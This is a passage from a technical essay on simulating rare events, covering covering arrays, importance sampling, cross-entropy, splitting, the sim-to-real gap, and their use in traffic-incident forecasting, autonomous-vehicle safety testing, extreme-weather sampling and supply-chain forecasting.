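| 9 | End | Right | Medium | Dry |

The full set has 81 scenarios. The six pairs of parameters have nine combinations each, or 54 in total. Each run contains six of these, and the nine runs together include each of the 54 exactly once. Fog and high demand occur together in run 3, and fog and a blocked left lane in run 4, but no run has all three conditions. The array contains only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three parameters.

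The size of a covering array grows slowly with the number of parameters. If each parameter has five levels, a random run contains a given pair of levels with probability 1/25, so n random runs all miss it with probability (24/25)ⁿ. Eight parameters have 700 such pairs. After 161 random runs, the expected number of missing pairs is below 1, so some set of 161 runs must contain all 700. By the same calculation, some set of 193 runs covers all pairs of 15 parameters, and some set of 1,364 runs covers all triples, which take 17 hours to compute. Careful constructions need fewer runs.

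Engineers must first divide continuous parameters into intervals, and their choice of intervals can hide a sudden change. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore combines a two-way or three-way array with extra tests at the interval boundaries. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes another common approach, in which engineers first cover the combinations of intervals and then draw exact values at random within them.

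### Why covering a combination does not teach it to a model

Covering arrays come from software testing. If a program always fails when two particular settings occur together, a two-way array is guaranteed to trigger the failure. A t-way array extends this guarantee to combinations of up to t settings. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) points out that a fault may need a combination of more than t, which is why testers usually add other methods, such as random tests.

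A trained model has no comparable guarantee. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that a deterministic software fault has to appear only once for testers to find it, but a model learns from repeated examples, so one occurrence of a combination may not influence it. They therefore measured whether each combination occurred in a training set and how often. In a pilot study on one data set, uneven frequencies sometimes improved a model's performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding data did not always remove the effect.

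An additive model of the four parameters has nine numbers to estimate, so the nine runs above are just enough to fit it, with none left over to check whether the effects add up. A model that also includes interactions between pairs has 33 numbers to estimate. The nine runs contain every pair of levels, but they cannot determine the effects of those pairs, because each pair appears only once, with one combination of the other two parameters. If the delay in run 3 is unusually long, the cause could be fog with high demand, fog with a blocked right lane or several other pairs.

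Better coverage can still improve training. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues used coverage to choose training images of handwritten digits and obtained robust models. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which a data set with greater coverage produced a better model. A covering array is therefore a reasonable starting point for choosing simulations, provided that engineers then repeat runs and test the model on scenarios outside the array.

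### A surrogate for incident travel times

In September 2026, Saroj, Myers and Niu came close to directly testing the claim that a model trained on simulations prepared in advance will fail on other incidents. In *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction*, they simulated part of the road network of Nashville, Tennessee (1,037 junctions and 1,601 road segments). They trained a graph neural network, which combines the data at each junction with data from connected junctions, to forecast travel times on 12 routes.

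The researchers created each incident by stopping a vehicle in a lane at 8:15 a.m. for 30, 40 or 50 minutes. They also ran the simulation with the same random seed but no blockage, so the same vehicles made the same trips. The difference between the two runs is the delay the blockage caused. Real traffic data can't provide this comparison, because nobody can observe the same morning both with and without the incident. The training data came from 80 runs without incidents and 360 with them, covering 12 locations, three durations and ten random seeds.

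For each of the 129 intersections with traffic signals, the model uses the number of vehicles arriving each minute from four directions over 15 minutes. Another input is whether a blockage is active anywhere in the network. The model forecasts the travel times of vehicles departing 5 to 15 minutes later. One forecast takes about 53 milliseconds on a single processor core.

Saroj and colleagues measured the total error as a share of total travel time:

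| Test cases | Relative error |
|---|---|
| All test cases, with and without incidents | 9.67% |
| During a blockage at a familiar location | 6.45% |
| 30 locations not used in training | 13.62% |

Trips took longer during incidents, so an error of the same number of seconds was a smaller share of the travel time. The 6.45% therefore does not show that forecasts were better during incidents. The results at familiar locations also overstate accuracy, because the researchers divided overlapping time windows at random between training and testing, and a test window could share 14 of its 15 minutes with a training window.

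The 30 new locations are a better test. The error was between 7% and 9% for most of them, close to the 7.4% by which travel times in the simulator itself varied between random seeds when there was no incident. Training on 12 locations, less than 1% of the road segments, was therefore enough for the model to make useful forecasts for most of the new ones. But the error was much larger at a few locations, reaching 63.94% at one.

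Peled and colleagues were thus right that such a model will underperform on some scenarios. But the model handled most of the new locations well, so this doesn't show that every incident needs its own simulation. A road network also has a finite number of segments, so engineers can look in advance for locations where the model performs poorly and add training runs there. Saroj and colleagues suggest that the blockage input may be part of the problem, because it indicates that there is a blockage but not where. They are working on a version that includes the location.

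The researchers varied few of the parameters listed in the 2020 argument. All the incidents were single-lane blockages that began at the same time of day, with the same average demand, and the test at new locations used only the 40-minute duration. The experiment did not cover complete road closures, bad weather, several incidents at once or real traffic. The researchers are still working on training with several levels of demand. They did not test the model they had trained without incidents on incidents, so the results do not show how much the simulated blockages improved the forecasts.

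The surrogate's speed is also less useful than it looks for checking hypothetical incidents, because the model needs traffic counts that already reflect the blockage. If the blockage has not happened, those counts have to come from a simulator. During a real incident, the counts take time to change. In the examples Saroj and colleagues plot, the forecasts begin 20 minutes after the blockage.

### Measured coverage in automated driving

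Developers of automated cars face the same counting problem when they choose test scenarios. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that included the views of industry practitioners, reports that it is still difficult to set a target for coverage and to cover spaces with many parameters. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026), developers usually assess coverage for one factor at a time, or for interactions of at most two or three.

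Coverage of single factors is easy to achieve. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 100% coverage from more than 1,000 simulated scenarios, which tested all seven intervals of the car's speed, all eight of the approach angle and all nine of the initial distance. Nine well-chosen scenarios would have achieved the same score. These three parameters alone have 504 combinations of intervals, and the score does not measure how many of them were tested. *WM-Cov* (2026) uses a score that also includes coverage of selected pairs of factors, because failures in automated driving often come from interactions between the context and a vehicle's behaviour.

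Any such score depends on how finely developers divide the scenarios. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, grouped three-second recordings from German motorways into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then estimated how many recordings one would need to be 95% sure of seeing every known category, plus a new one with a given probability:

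| Probability of the new category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The researchers had 9,841 recordings for training. By this test, that was enough for a new category with a probability of 1 in 1,000 if they used 64 categories, but not if they used 128, because the finer division creates rarer categories, which take longer to find. For a new category with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the number of categories hardly matters, because the new one is so rare that it determines how many recordings are needed. That number is close to the 300,000 given by the 3/n rule.

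The Good–Turing method, which Pal and colleagues use, could test how unusual road incidents are. It estimates the probability that the next case will be of an unseen kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. If 1,500 of Alameda's 14,687 incidents each had a unique combination of parameters, the next incident would have about a 10% chance of having a new combination. This figure, too, would rise if the incidents were described in more detail. When Pal and colleagues divided their sensor recordings finely enough, about 95% of the probability fell on kinds with fewer than five examples.

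Simulated collections can also miss situations that are common on real roads. Mühlenstädt and Bause compared 17,000 recorded traffic scenes with 2,050 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, in which a script had varied the vehicles and their behaviour largely at random. The simulated scenes contained too much simple following and too few complicated interactions:

| Situation | Recorded scenes | Simulated scenes |
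|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Following and overtaking in the same scene | 15.2% | 1.8% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A vehicle pulling out of its lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |

Some situations that did appear in the simulation lacked part of their normal range of speeds. For instance, few simulated vehicles in the neighbouring lane travelled at 12 to 15 metres per second, although such speeds were common in the recordings.

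The script that generated the scenes caused these gaps, since CARLA can simulate a car leaving its lane at an intersection. At a rate of 0.3%, a developer would have to generate more than 300,000 random scenes to collect 1,000 of this kind, but only 1,000 by specifying the manoeuvre directly.

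## Steering a simulator toward rare events

Engineers can stage a rare case directly only if they know what causes it. They can easily put a stopped lorry in a lane, but they may not know which combination of blocked lane, traffic demand and driver behaviour makes the queue reach the previous junction. If they don't, they have to simulate random scenarios to see which ones produce the event, and almost none will.

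Plain Monte Carlo simulation draws each scenario with the probability that it has in ordinary conditions. If the event occurs in k of n runs, the estimate of its probability p is k/n. The typical error of this estimate, as a share of p, is

relative error = √((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np)

Estimating an event's probability with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 occurrences, however rare the event is. For a one-in-a-million event, that requires about 100 million runs, which would take 143 years on one machine with Peled and colleagues' simulator.

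### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a new distribution in which the event is more common, then gives each run a weight to compensate. The weight is a likelihood ratio, the scenario's ordinary probability divided by its probability under the new distribution. From n runs, the engineer calculates

estimate of p = (sum of the weights of the runs that produce the event) / n

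This uses the same identity as the correction for covariate shift, except that the engineer chooses the sampling distribution. The estimate is correct on average as long as that distribution gives some probability to every scenario that can produce the event.

Suppose the queue reaches the junction only when a lane is blocked and demand is exceptional, and each of these happens independently on one morning in 1,000. The event then has a probability of one in a million. An engineer who suspects these factors simulates each of them in half of the runs. The event now occurs in a quarter of the runs, each with a weight of (0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5) = 0.000004. If 75 runs out of 300 produce the event, the estimate is 75 × 0.000004 / 300, or one in a million. Its relative error is 10%, the same as for 100 million plain runs.

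The method is much less reliable when the event has a cause that the engineer has overlooked. Suppose signal failures also make the queue reach the junction, on one additional morning in a million. The true probability is now two in a million, but almost every set of 300 runs contains no signal failure and gives an estimate of about one in a million, with a small apparent error. In about one set out of 13,000, a signal fails while the road is open and demand is ordinary. That run has a weight of about 4 and raises the estimate to 1.3%, more than 6,000 times too high. The estimates are correct on average only because of these rare overestimates.

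Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, describe this danger for events that can arise in two separate regions of the scenario space. They find the most probable point of each region and sample around all of these points. They can do this systematically because they know the structure of the neural networks and decision trees they study. A tester who cannot look inside a car's software has no guarantee of finding every region. If the simulator cannot represent signal failures at all, no sampling distribution will reveal them.

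### The cross-entropy method

The ideal sampling distribution would contain only scenarios that produce the event, in their ordinary proportions. Every weight would then equal p, the event's probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. But *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) points out that using this distribution requires already knowing p.

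The cross-entropy method approximates it in rounds. It needs a score for how close each run came to the event, such as the shortest time to collision:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current sampling distribution.
2. Select the runs with the most dangerous scores, for example the top 10%. If more than 10% of the runs produce the event, select all of those instead.
3. Fit a new sampling distribution to the selected runs, using likelihood ratios as weights so that it favours the more probable ways of getting close to the event.
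4. Repeat, then draw a fresh set of runs from the final distribution for the estimate.

Take an event that occurs when demand is more than 4.75 standard deviations above average, which has a probability of one in a million if demand follows a bell curve. If the method adjusts only the average of the simulated demand, large batches would give these results, in standard deviations:

| Round | Average demand simulated | Lowest demand selected | Average for the next round |
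|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 4.75 | 4.95 |

With the final distribution, the event occurs in 58% of runs, and about 540 runs give an error of 10%. The first batch only needed some runs that were closer to the event than others, even if none came near it.

O'Kelly and colleagues used the method to test two driving programs on a simulated 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California, among five other vehicles. About 500 parameters set the starting positions and speeds and the way the other vehicles drove. The method learned to generate scenarios in which other vehicles boxed in the car under test and those behind it drove about 20% faster. Such a search favours events with low scores, so it also produced many sideswipes. The researchers measured the time to collision from the car's centre, which gives a side impact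 a lower score than a frontal one.

The final distributions produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain Monte Carlo sampling, but this comparison leaves out the runs used in the search. For the first program, the search took 500,000 runs. Another 100,000 runs then gave an estimate of 20 in a million for the probability of the rarest event, with a standard error of 9 in a million. Using all 600,000 runs for plain sampling would have given a standard error of about 5 in a million. For the second program, which drove from camera images, the search took only 20,000 runs. The final 50,000 runs gave a smaller error for the rarest event than using all 70,000 runs for plain sampling would have.

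### Why the weights degenerate

A run's weight is the product of one likelihood ratio for each parameter that the sampling distribution changes, so unnecessary changes increase the number of runs needed. Suppose the sampling distribution shifts a normally distributed parameter that has no effect on the event by half a standard deviation. This multiplies the average squared weight by e^0.25, or 1.28, and the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion. Ten such shifts multiply the average squared weight by 12, and 100 multiply it by about 70 billion.

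The weights from those 100 shifts still average 1, but a typical weight is about 0.000004. The average depends on enormous weights so rare that no practical set of runs will include one, which usually makes the estimate far too low. Peled and colleagues saw the number of parameters as the obstacle to simulating incidents in advance, and it is an obstacle here too.

O'Kelly and colleagues limited how much their importance weights varied by restricting the search. Of the roughly 500 parameters, 404 belonged to a neural network that imitated human drivers, and the method could shift the average of each by no more than 0.01. Such limits also reduce how common the method can make the event.

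In a driving simulator, every time step also adds a factor to the product. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) therefore changed the traffic only at selected moments, when they made one vehicle more likely to perform a dangerous manoeuvre. At all other times the vehicles behave naturally, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and leaves the product unchanged.

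### Crash rates of automated cars

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose those moments and manoeuvres, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Ordinary training failed because of the curse of rarity, so they trained the network only on critical moments, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps.

On a simulated two-lane highway with natural traffic, the car under test crashed about once in every 6.3 million drives of 400 metres. Estimating this rate to within 30% took 190 million plain drives, enough for about 30 crashes. With the trained vehicles, it took 91,000 drives on average, about 2,100 times fewer. These figures exclude the drives used for training, but developers can reuse that training across many tests. The same vehicles made tests of a second driving model about 1,000 times faster without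 retraining.

Making crashes more frequent in the simulator does not necessarily improve the estimate of the crash rate. In one variant, the network trained on drives it had steered itself. Crashes became much more frequent during training, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. The researchers avoided this by collecting all the training drives with a fixed sampling rule.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent safety test that includes this approach. A competency test first covers each basic skill, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in, with cases of varying difficulty. It uses no likelihood ratios because it does not estimate a crash rate. A second test estimates that rate by putting the car in continuous traffic and weighting every crash by its likelihood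 ratio.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), from the same group, reports results for Autoware, an open-source driving program. Autoware passed 6 of 14 competencies, and its estimated crash rate was 3 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, compared with 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The method is therefore far more useful for testing safe cars than unsafe ones.

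### Splitting

Splitting makes a rare event more frequent without changing the probabilities inside the simulator. The program pauses its runs at set points, discards those that are far from the event and replaces them with copies of the closest. The copies then receive different random draws, so they develop differently.

Suppose a queue has to pass six marks on the road to cause gridlock. One run in ten reaches the first mark, and one in ten of the runs that reach any mark also reaches the next. The probability of gridlock is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The program starts N runs, of which about N/10 reach the first mark. It copies these until it has N runs again, continues them all from that mark, and does the same at each later mark until runs reach the sixth. It then estimates the probability of gridlock by multiplying the fractions of runs that reached the next mark at each of the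 six stages.

The squared relative error of each share is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N), or 9/N. If the six shares are independent, their squared errors add up to approximately 54/N. An error of 10% corresponds to a squared error of 0.01, which requires N = 5,400. The six stages then take 32,400 runs in total, about 3,100 times fewer than plain Monte Carlo, even if a run through one stage takes as long as a complete run. With only three marks, each reached with probability 0.01, the same accuracy would take 89,100 runs.

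The calculation assumes that every run reaching a mark has the same chance of reaching the next, whichever run it was copied from. In practice, copies of the same run have more similar outcomes than this assumes. If a few of the runs at the first mark have exceptional demand, their descendants may fill the later stages. The 5,400 runs at the last stage then represent only a few independent mornings, and the error is larger than 10%.

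The choice of score matters even more. If a queue's present length poorly predicts its later growth, the program copies the wrong runs and discards those that would have led to gridlock.

### Heatwaves that occur once in thousands of years

Finding a good score is a serious problem in weather. Researchers have successfully used the current temperature as the score to steer simulations toward unusually hot seasons, because a hot spell early in the season raises the seasonal average. But the current temperature is a poor predictor of a single hot week later in the summer.

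In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used AI forecasts as the score instead. They trained a data-driven model on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified global climate model. They then started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July, aiming for extreme heat over either France or the US Midwest in the first week of August. The data-driven model made 100 forecasts from each run ten days before that week, five days before it and at its start. The runs with the hottest average forecasts were the most likely to be copied, and weights corrected for the copying.

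PlaSim is fast enough for the researchers to check the results against 50,000 ordinary runs:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 ordinary runs | Accurate for heatwaves up to about once in 50 years |
| 400 runs, copied by current temperature | Levelled off at about once in 100 years, falsely suggesting a maximum temperature |
| 400 runs, copied by AI forecast | Accurate up to once in 50,000 years |
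| 50,000 runs of the data-driven model alone | Wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade |

The data-driven model produced hotter weeks than any in its training data, so it could extrapolate to some extent, but it got their frequency wrong. It was still good enough to rank the runs, and PlaSim's equations produced the heatwaves themselves.

Ordinary simulation would need more than 100 times as many runs to produce as many once-in-10,000-years heatwaves as the method did. In the Midwest, the method reduced the variance of the estimated probability by a similar factor. In France, it reduced the variance by a factor of at most 25, and by a factor of 10 for the rarest events, perhaps because the data-driven model ignores soil moisture, which seems to matter more there.

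These speed-ups leave out the computing time for the data-driven model's forecasts. Each run simulated 37 days with PlaSim and needed about 3,600 days of forecasts. The data-driven model was only about ten times as fast as PlaSim, on different hardware, so the forecasts took roughly ten times as long as the simulation. Counting them would reduce a speed-up of 100 to about 9. Full-scale climate models are much slower than PlaSim, and with a data-driven model 10,000 times as fast as the physics-based one, the forecasts would add only about 1% to the computing time.

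All the runs began from the same state on 2 July, so "once in 10,000 years" here means one in 10,000 repeats of that particular summer. For France, the researchers chose the starting state that led to the hottest target week in the 100-year training record. Estimating the frequency over all summers would require runs that start earlier or from many different states.

### Making a gray swan from an ordinary hurricane

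Someone who only wants to know whether an extreme event is possible can search for it directly. Hakim and Agrawal did this with NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a learned component. The model can calculate how a small change anywhere in the starting state would affect the forecast, so gradient descent can adjust the starting state until the forecast contains the desired storm.

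They began with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north to Canada in 2022, and aimed for a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The search minimized a sum of three terms:

total = (forecast pressure height − target)² + penalty for changing the starting state + penalty for abrupt change in the first hour

The pressure height is the height of the 1,000 hPa pressure surface near where Sandy came ashore, and it is lower in a stronger storm. The last penalty suppresses noise that would vanish soon after the forecast starts. After 1,000 steps, the search found a small change to the starting state that sent the storm westward and lowered its central pressure to 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa in Sandy itself. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding weather, especially a trough in the jet stream that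 merged with the hurricane. With the same settings, the search turned four other Atlantic hurricanes into similar storms, with central pressures of 922 to 936 hPa.

The method does not estimate how likely the storm is. Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 forecasts with random changes of about the same size, and none came close to the gray swan. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that such changes probably produce a storm like it less than 0.3% of the time. The storm's strength depends on how large a change the user allows. When the penalty on changing the starting state was five times as large, the pressure was 940 hPa, and without the penalty it was 896 hPa.

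### Which samples suit which purpose

Estimating a probability, finding failures and producing training data all require rare events, but each needs a different kind of sample. An estimate needs a sample that covers every way the event can happen, with a correct weight for each run. In Feng and colleagues' highway test, the unweighted crash rate was 3.2 per 1,000 drives, or one crash every 125 km. That is about 20,000 times the true rate in natural traffic, which is about one crash every 2.5 million km.

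The altered traffic exaggerates some failures more than others, so dividing every result by 20,000 would not correct the counts. Suppose sideswipes occur in one drive per million and rear-end crashes in ten per million, but the altered traffic produces sideswipes in 10% of drives and rear-end crashes in 1%. The raw counts would make sideswipes look ten times as common as rear-end crashes when they are actually a tenth as common, and a developer who relied on those counts would fix the wrong fault first.

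For the same reason, the failure rate in a competency test is not the probability of failure on real roads. Autoware collided in 79% of the test cases in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, but the testers had deliberately included many difficult cases.

Finding a failure takes only one example, which needs no weight. Liu and colleagues found in tests that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the fault without needing to know how often it occurred. Likelihood becomes useful again when a search finds more faults than developers can fix. O'Kelly and colleagues criticize searches for any crash at all because such searches do not identify which crashes are likely enough to deserve priority. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* therefore lists the search for the most likely failure as a separate goal.

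Training data need variety, along with ordinary cases for contrast. A model trained only on mornings when the queue reached the junction could not learn to recognize mornings when it would not. Splitting may supply less variety than the same number of independent events would. In Lancelin and colleagues' Midwest runs, heatwaves rarer than once in 1,000 years increasingly shared recent ancestors, so many differed only in their last few days.

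Whether a model can train on unweighted runs depends on what the engineer changed. If the simulator produces high demand more often and the model receives demand as an input, the change is only covariate shift, and a flexible model can learn without weights. But if a lorry breaks down in half of the runs and the model receives only the speeds from before the breakdown, the change causes concept shift. The model would then predict slowdowns in normal traffic, as it does when incidents get too much weight in training.

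Restoring the weights corrects this, but it also makes the breakdowns count as little as they do in real data. The model still benefits from learning from thousands of different breakdowns instead of three. Forecasts made after the breakdown avoid this trade-off if the model takes the blocked lane as an input.

A search that pushes too far may fill the training data with situations that a model will never encounter. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) addresses this by penalizing simulated traffic for departing from its ordinary distribution, and uses the resulting encounters as a curriculum for automated cars. In weather, Lancelin and colleagues and Hakim and Agrawal propose using their generated extremes as training data, but neither group tested whether doing so improves forecasts. A direct test would be to add generated storms to the FourCastNet training set without strong cyclones, and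 see whether the model can then forecast the real Category 5 storms that it missed.

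## Whether simulated rare cases match reality

A model trained on simulated crashes or storms learns how the simulator behaves, which may differ from how the world behaves. Its error in any scenario is the sum of two parts:

prediction − real outcome = (prediction − simulator's outcome) + (simulator's outcome − real outcome)

The first bracket is the learning error, which is whatever the model failed to learn from the simulator. The second is the simulation-to-reality gap.

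Suppose 1,800 vehicles an hour arrive at a blocked lane. In the simulator 1,400 an hour get past, but on the road only 1,200 do because drivers hesitate. After half an hour the queue contains 200 vehicles in the simulator and 300 on the road. A model trained on a few simulator runs might predict 160, which is 140 too few. The learning error accounts for 40 of these, and the gap between the simulator and the road accounts for the other 100. With unlimited runs, a flexible model would predict 200, still 100 too few.

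More runs reduce only the learning error. If this error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 40 vehicles after 100 runs, the forecast's root mean square error is √(40² + 100²), or 108 vehicles. If the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, it falls to 4 after 10,000 runs, and the root mean square error is √(4² + 100²), or just over 100. Further training can even make a forecast worse, because a model that happened to predict 250 after a few runs would be closer to the truth than the fully trained one.

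Tests on new simulator runs measure only the learning error. The Nashville surrogate's errors of 7–9% at most new locations are learning errors, because Saroj and colleagues compared its forecasts with their simulator, not with real traffic. Importance sampling has the same limitation. If the simulated drivers brake better than real drivers, its estimate converges on a crash rate that is too low.

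### Wrong values and omitted parameters

Simulators often leave out details that seem minor, such as friction, changes in light and sensor delays. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, name such simplification as a major cause of the gap between simulation and reality. They add that simulated data are usually cleaner than real data and often lack their noise, variability and rare events. Adding artificial noise rarely reproduces the full complexity of real conditions.

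Engineers can tune a parameter that has the wrong value, but not one that the simulator lacks. Suppose 1,300 vehicles an hour get past a blocked lane in dry weather and 1,000 in rain, and a quarter of the recorded incidents happened in rain. A simulator with no setting for weather, tuned to the average, lets 1,225 vehicles an hour through in every case. If 1,800 vehicles arrive per hour, it produces a queue of about 290 after half an hour, but the real queue would be 250 in dry weather and 400 in rain.

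Running every combination of the simulator's parameters would not reveal this error, because rain isn't one of them. The spread of an ensemble would not reveal it either, because every run leaves out rain.

It is hard to think of every parameter that matters. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision involving a driverless taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. The car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A list of scenarios that includes a parameter for hand signals, but not for whether the car can see them, would miss this case.

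### Why the gap is hardest to measure for rare events

Engineers measure the gap by comparing the simulator with recorded outcomes, and most records describe ordinary conditions. Different settings can agree in those conditions and disagree in an incident. Take the rule in which drivers leave a standstill distance plus their speed multiplied by a headway time:

| | 3 m and 1 second | 5 m and 0.92 seconds |
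|---|---|---|
| Gap at 90 km/h | 28 m | 28 m |
| Gap at 7.2 km/h | 5.0 m | 6.8 m |
| Length of a queue of 300 cars in one lane | 3.0 km | 3.6 km |

The last row assumes cars 5 m long in a queue moving at 7.2 km/h. Between 80 and 100 km/h, the two gaps differ by only about 20 cm, so measurements of free-flowing traffic could hardly distinguish them. But if the previous junction is 3.3 km back, the predicted queue blocks it under only one of the two settings.

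Recordings of an ordinary rush-hour queue would settle this question, but they would show much less about how drivers merge around a broken-down lorry, because drivers in an ordinary queue have no reason to.

There may also be too few real incidents on record to measure the gap, and there are none for kinds of events that have never happened. Suppose a simulator underestimates delays by 5 minutes on average, and its error varies between incidents with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. With three recorded incidents, the average error is uncertain by about 5.8 minutes, so the simulator could easily look unbiased. It takes 16 incidents to reduce this uncertainty to 2.5 minutes, half the bias.

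If engineers check the simulator only against the worst traffic jams, even a perfect simulator will look too mild, just as a perfect weather forecast does when evaluators check it only against the most extreme outcomes. Engineers should choose incidents by conditions known beforehand, such as a blocked lane at a certain level of demand.

### Randomizing the simulator's settings

When engineers don't know the right value of a simulation setting, they can vary it from run to run, a technique called domain randomization. Liu and David distinguish randomizing how a scene looks, such as its lighting and textures, from randomizing its physics, such as masses and friction. They cite object detectors trained on randomized images that did better than detectors trained on real data alone. In another of their examples, OpenAI trained a robotic hand in simulation with objects of varying size, mass and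 friction, and the skills transferred to the physical hand.

In the blocked-lane example, randomization can reduce the error or increase it. If engineers vary the number of vehicles that get past evenly between 1,000 and 1,600 an hour, the queue after half an hour ranges from 100 to 400 vehicles, and a model that minimizes squared error predicts the average, 250. Since the real queue is 300, randomization halves the error from 100 to 50. But if the original setting had been right, the real queue would have been 200, and randomization would have raised the error from 0 to 50.

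A model that outputs the range of 100 to 400 avoids false precision, but an operator might find a range that wide of little use. Measurements taken during the incident can narrow it.

Randomization works best when the model's inputs contain clues about the setting's value, or when one action works for every value. A robot can grip an object firmly enough for a wide range of weights, but no single forecast is right for queues of both 100 and 400 vehicles. The range also has to include the true value, and engineers can only randomize settings that the simulator has. If it has no setting for rain, varying the driver settings more widely might produce some of the long queues that rain causes, but the model would not learn to predict them when it rains.

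### Mixing real and simulated data

Another approach is to train on both real and simulated data, so that the real examples correct the simulated ones. This works well if the simulator makes the same error in ordinary traffic and in incidents. For example, if simulated vehicles are 5% too fast everywhere, data from ordinary mornings is enough to discover and correct the error. But that data cannot correct an error that occurs only when a lane is blocked.

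Mixing real and simulated data can also create a misleading correlation. If all of the ordinary mornings in the training data are real and all of the blocked lanes are simulated, a model can identify a blocked lane by the absence of sensor noise. Readings from a real incident are noisy, so the model may treat it as an ordinary morning. Kinchen and colleagues and Saroj and colleagues also simulated ordinary mornings, which removes this shortcut from the simulated part of the data.

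*Domain adaptation* is meant to remove such differences. Liu and David describe a method that alters simulated images to resemble real ones while preserving the content that matters for the task, without needing matched pairs of images. Making a simulated crash look more realistic doesn't change how the cars move, though. Other methods train a model to represent simulated and real data in similar ways. If most of the simulated data show incidents and most of the real data do not, such a model might learn to ignore the features that distinguish an incident.

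Even a few real incidents can improve a simulated estimate if engineers know roughly how accurate the simulator is. For example, the simulator that underestimates the average delay by 5 minutes can be combined with three real incidents, whose average has a typical error of 5.8 minutes. A weighted average of the two, with 43% on the real incidents and 57% on the simulator, has a typical error of 3.8 minutes.

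But the right weights depend on the simulator's bias, which engineers can estimate only from those three incidents. If they assumed a bias of 1 minute, they would give the real incidents a weight of 3%, and the typical error would be 4.9 minutes, almost the same as for the simulator alone. Engineers also can't use the same incident both to correct the simulator and to test it independently, so they may have to correct it with two incidents and test it on one.

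### A case in which simulated data worked better than real data

Despite the gap, simulated data can be a better guide than real records. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues at Amazon found this in a supply chain (*Ready from Day 1*, 2026). They wanted to forecast the total volume of goods arriving at a major retailer's warehouses. An automated policy decides how much to order of each of several hundred thousand products. A planner can reduce the total by announcing a cost for using warehouse capacity, which the policy takes into account when ordering each product.

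The simulator replays recorded demand, prices and delivery times, which the researchers assume do not depend on the ordering policy. It then calculates what a different policy would have ordered and how stocks would have changed. In two studies from different years, the researchers trained some forecasters on this output and others on historical records, and tested both on what actually happened. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average error size as a share of the actual volume. Each range covers forecasts from one to ten weeks ahead.

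| Forecaster | Trained on the simulator | Trained on historical records |
|---|---|---|
| First study, forecasting the total directly | 11.7–14.8% | 14.8–16.0% |
| First study, adding up forecasts for each product | 13.3–13.4% | 16.7–19.5% |
| Second study | 9.4–20.1% (two forecasters) | 25.2–28.1% (one forecaster) |

The simulator-trained forecasters mostly did better, although in the first study the confidence intervals overlap in seven of the eight comparisons. The second study's results are clearer, especially for the forecaster that predicted the total directly.

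The explanation is concept shift. The retailer had launched a new ordering policy, but the historical records came from earlier policies, so the same stocks and demand could now lead to different orders. The real data were accurate but reflected the old relation between these inputs and orders. The simulator ran the new policy, so its data reflected the new relation, though imperfectly.

When the team started the simulator from the real state of the warehouses, simulated arrivals differed from actual ones by 13.2% in the first study and 11.8% in the second. This error did less harm than training on an outdated policy.

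Adding a little real data had mixed effects. The researchers used the first observations under the new policy to fit a linear correction to the simulator-trained forecasts. The correction reduced the error of their best forecaster, which also receives a summary of the product mix, from 15.2% to 9.8% in normal operation and from 11.1% to 6.9% when capacity was restricted. It raised the error of the forecaster that adds up individual products from 16.4% to 20.1% and from 13.3% to 16.2% in the same two conditions. The researchers suspect that a linear correction can't fix the structure in this forecaster's errors.

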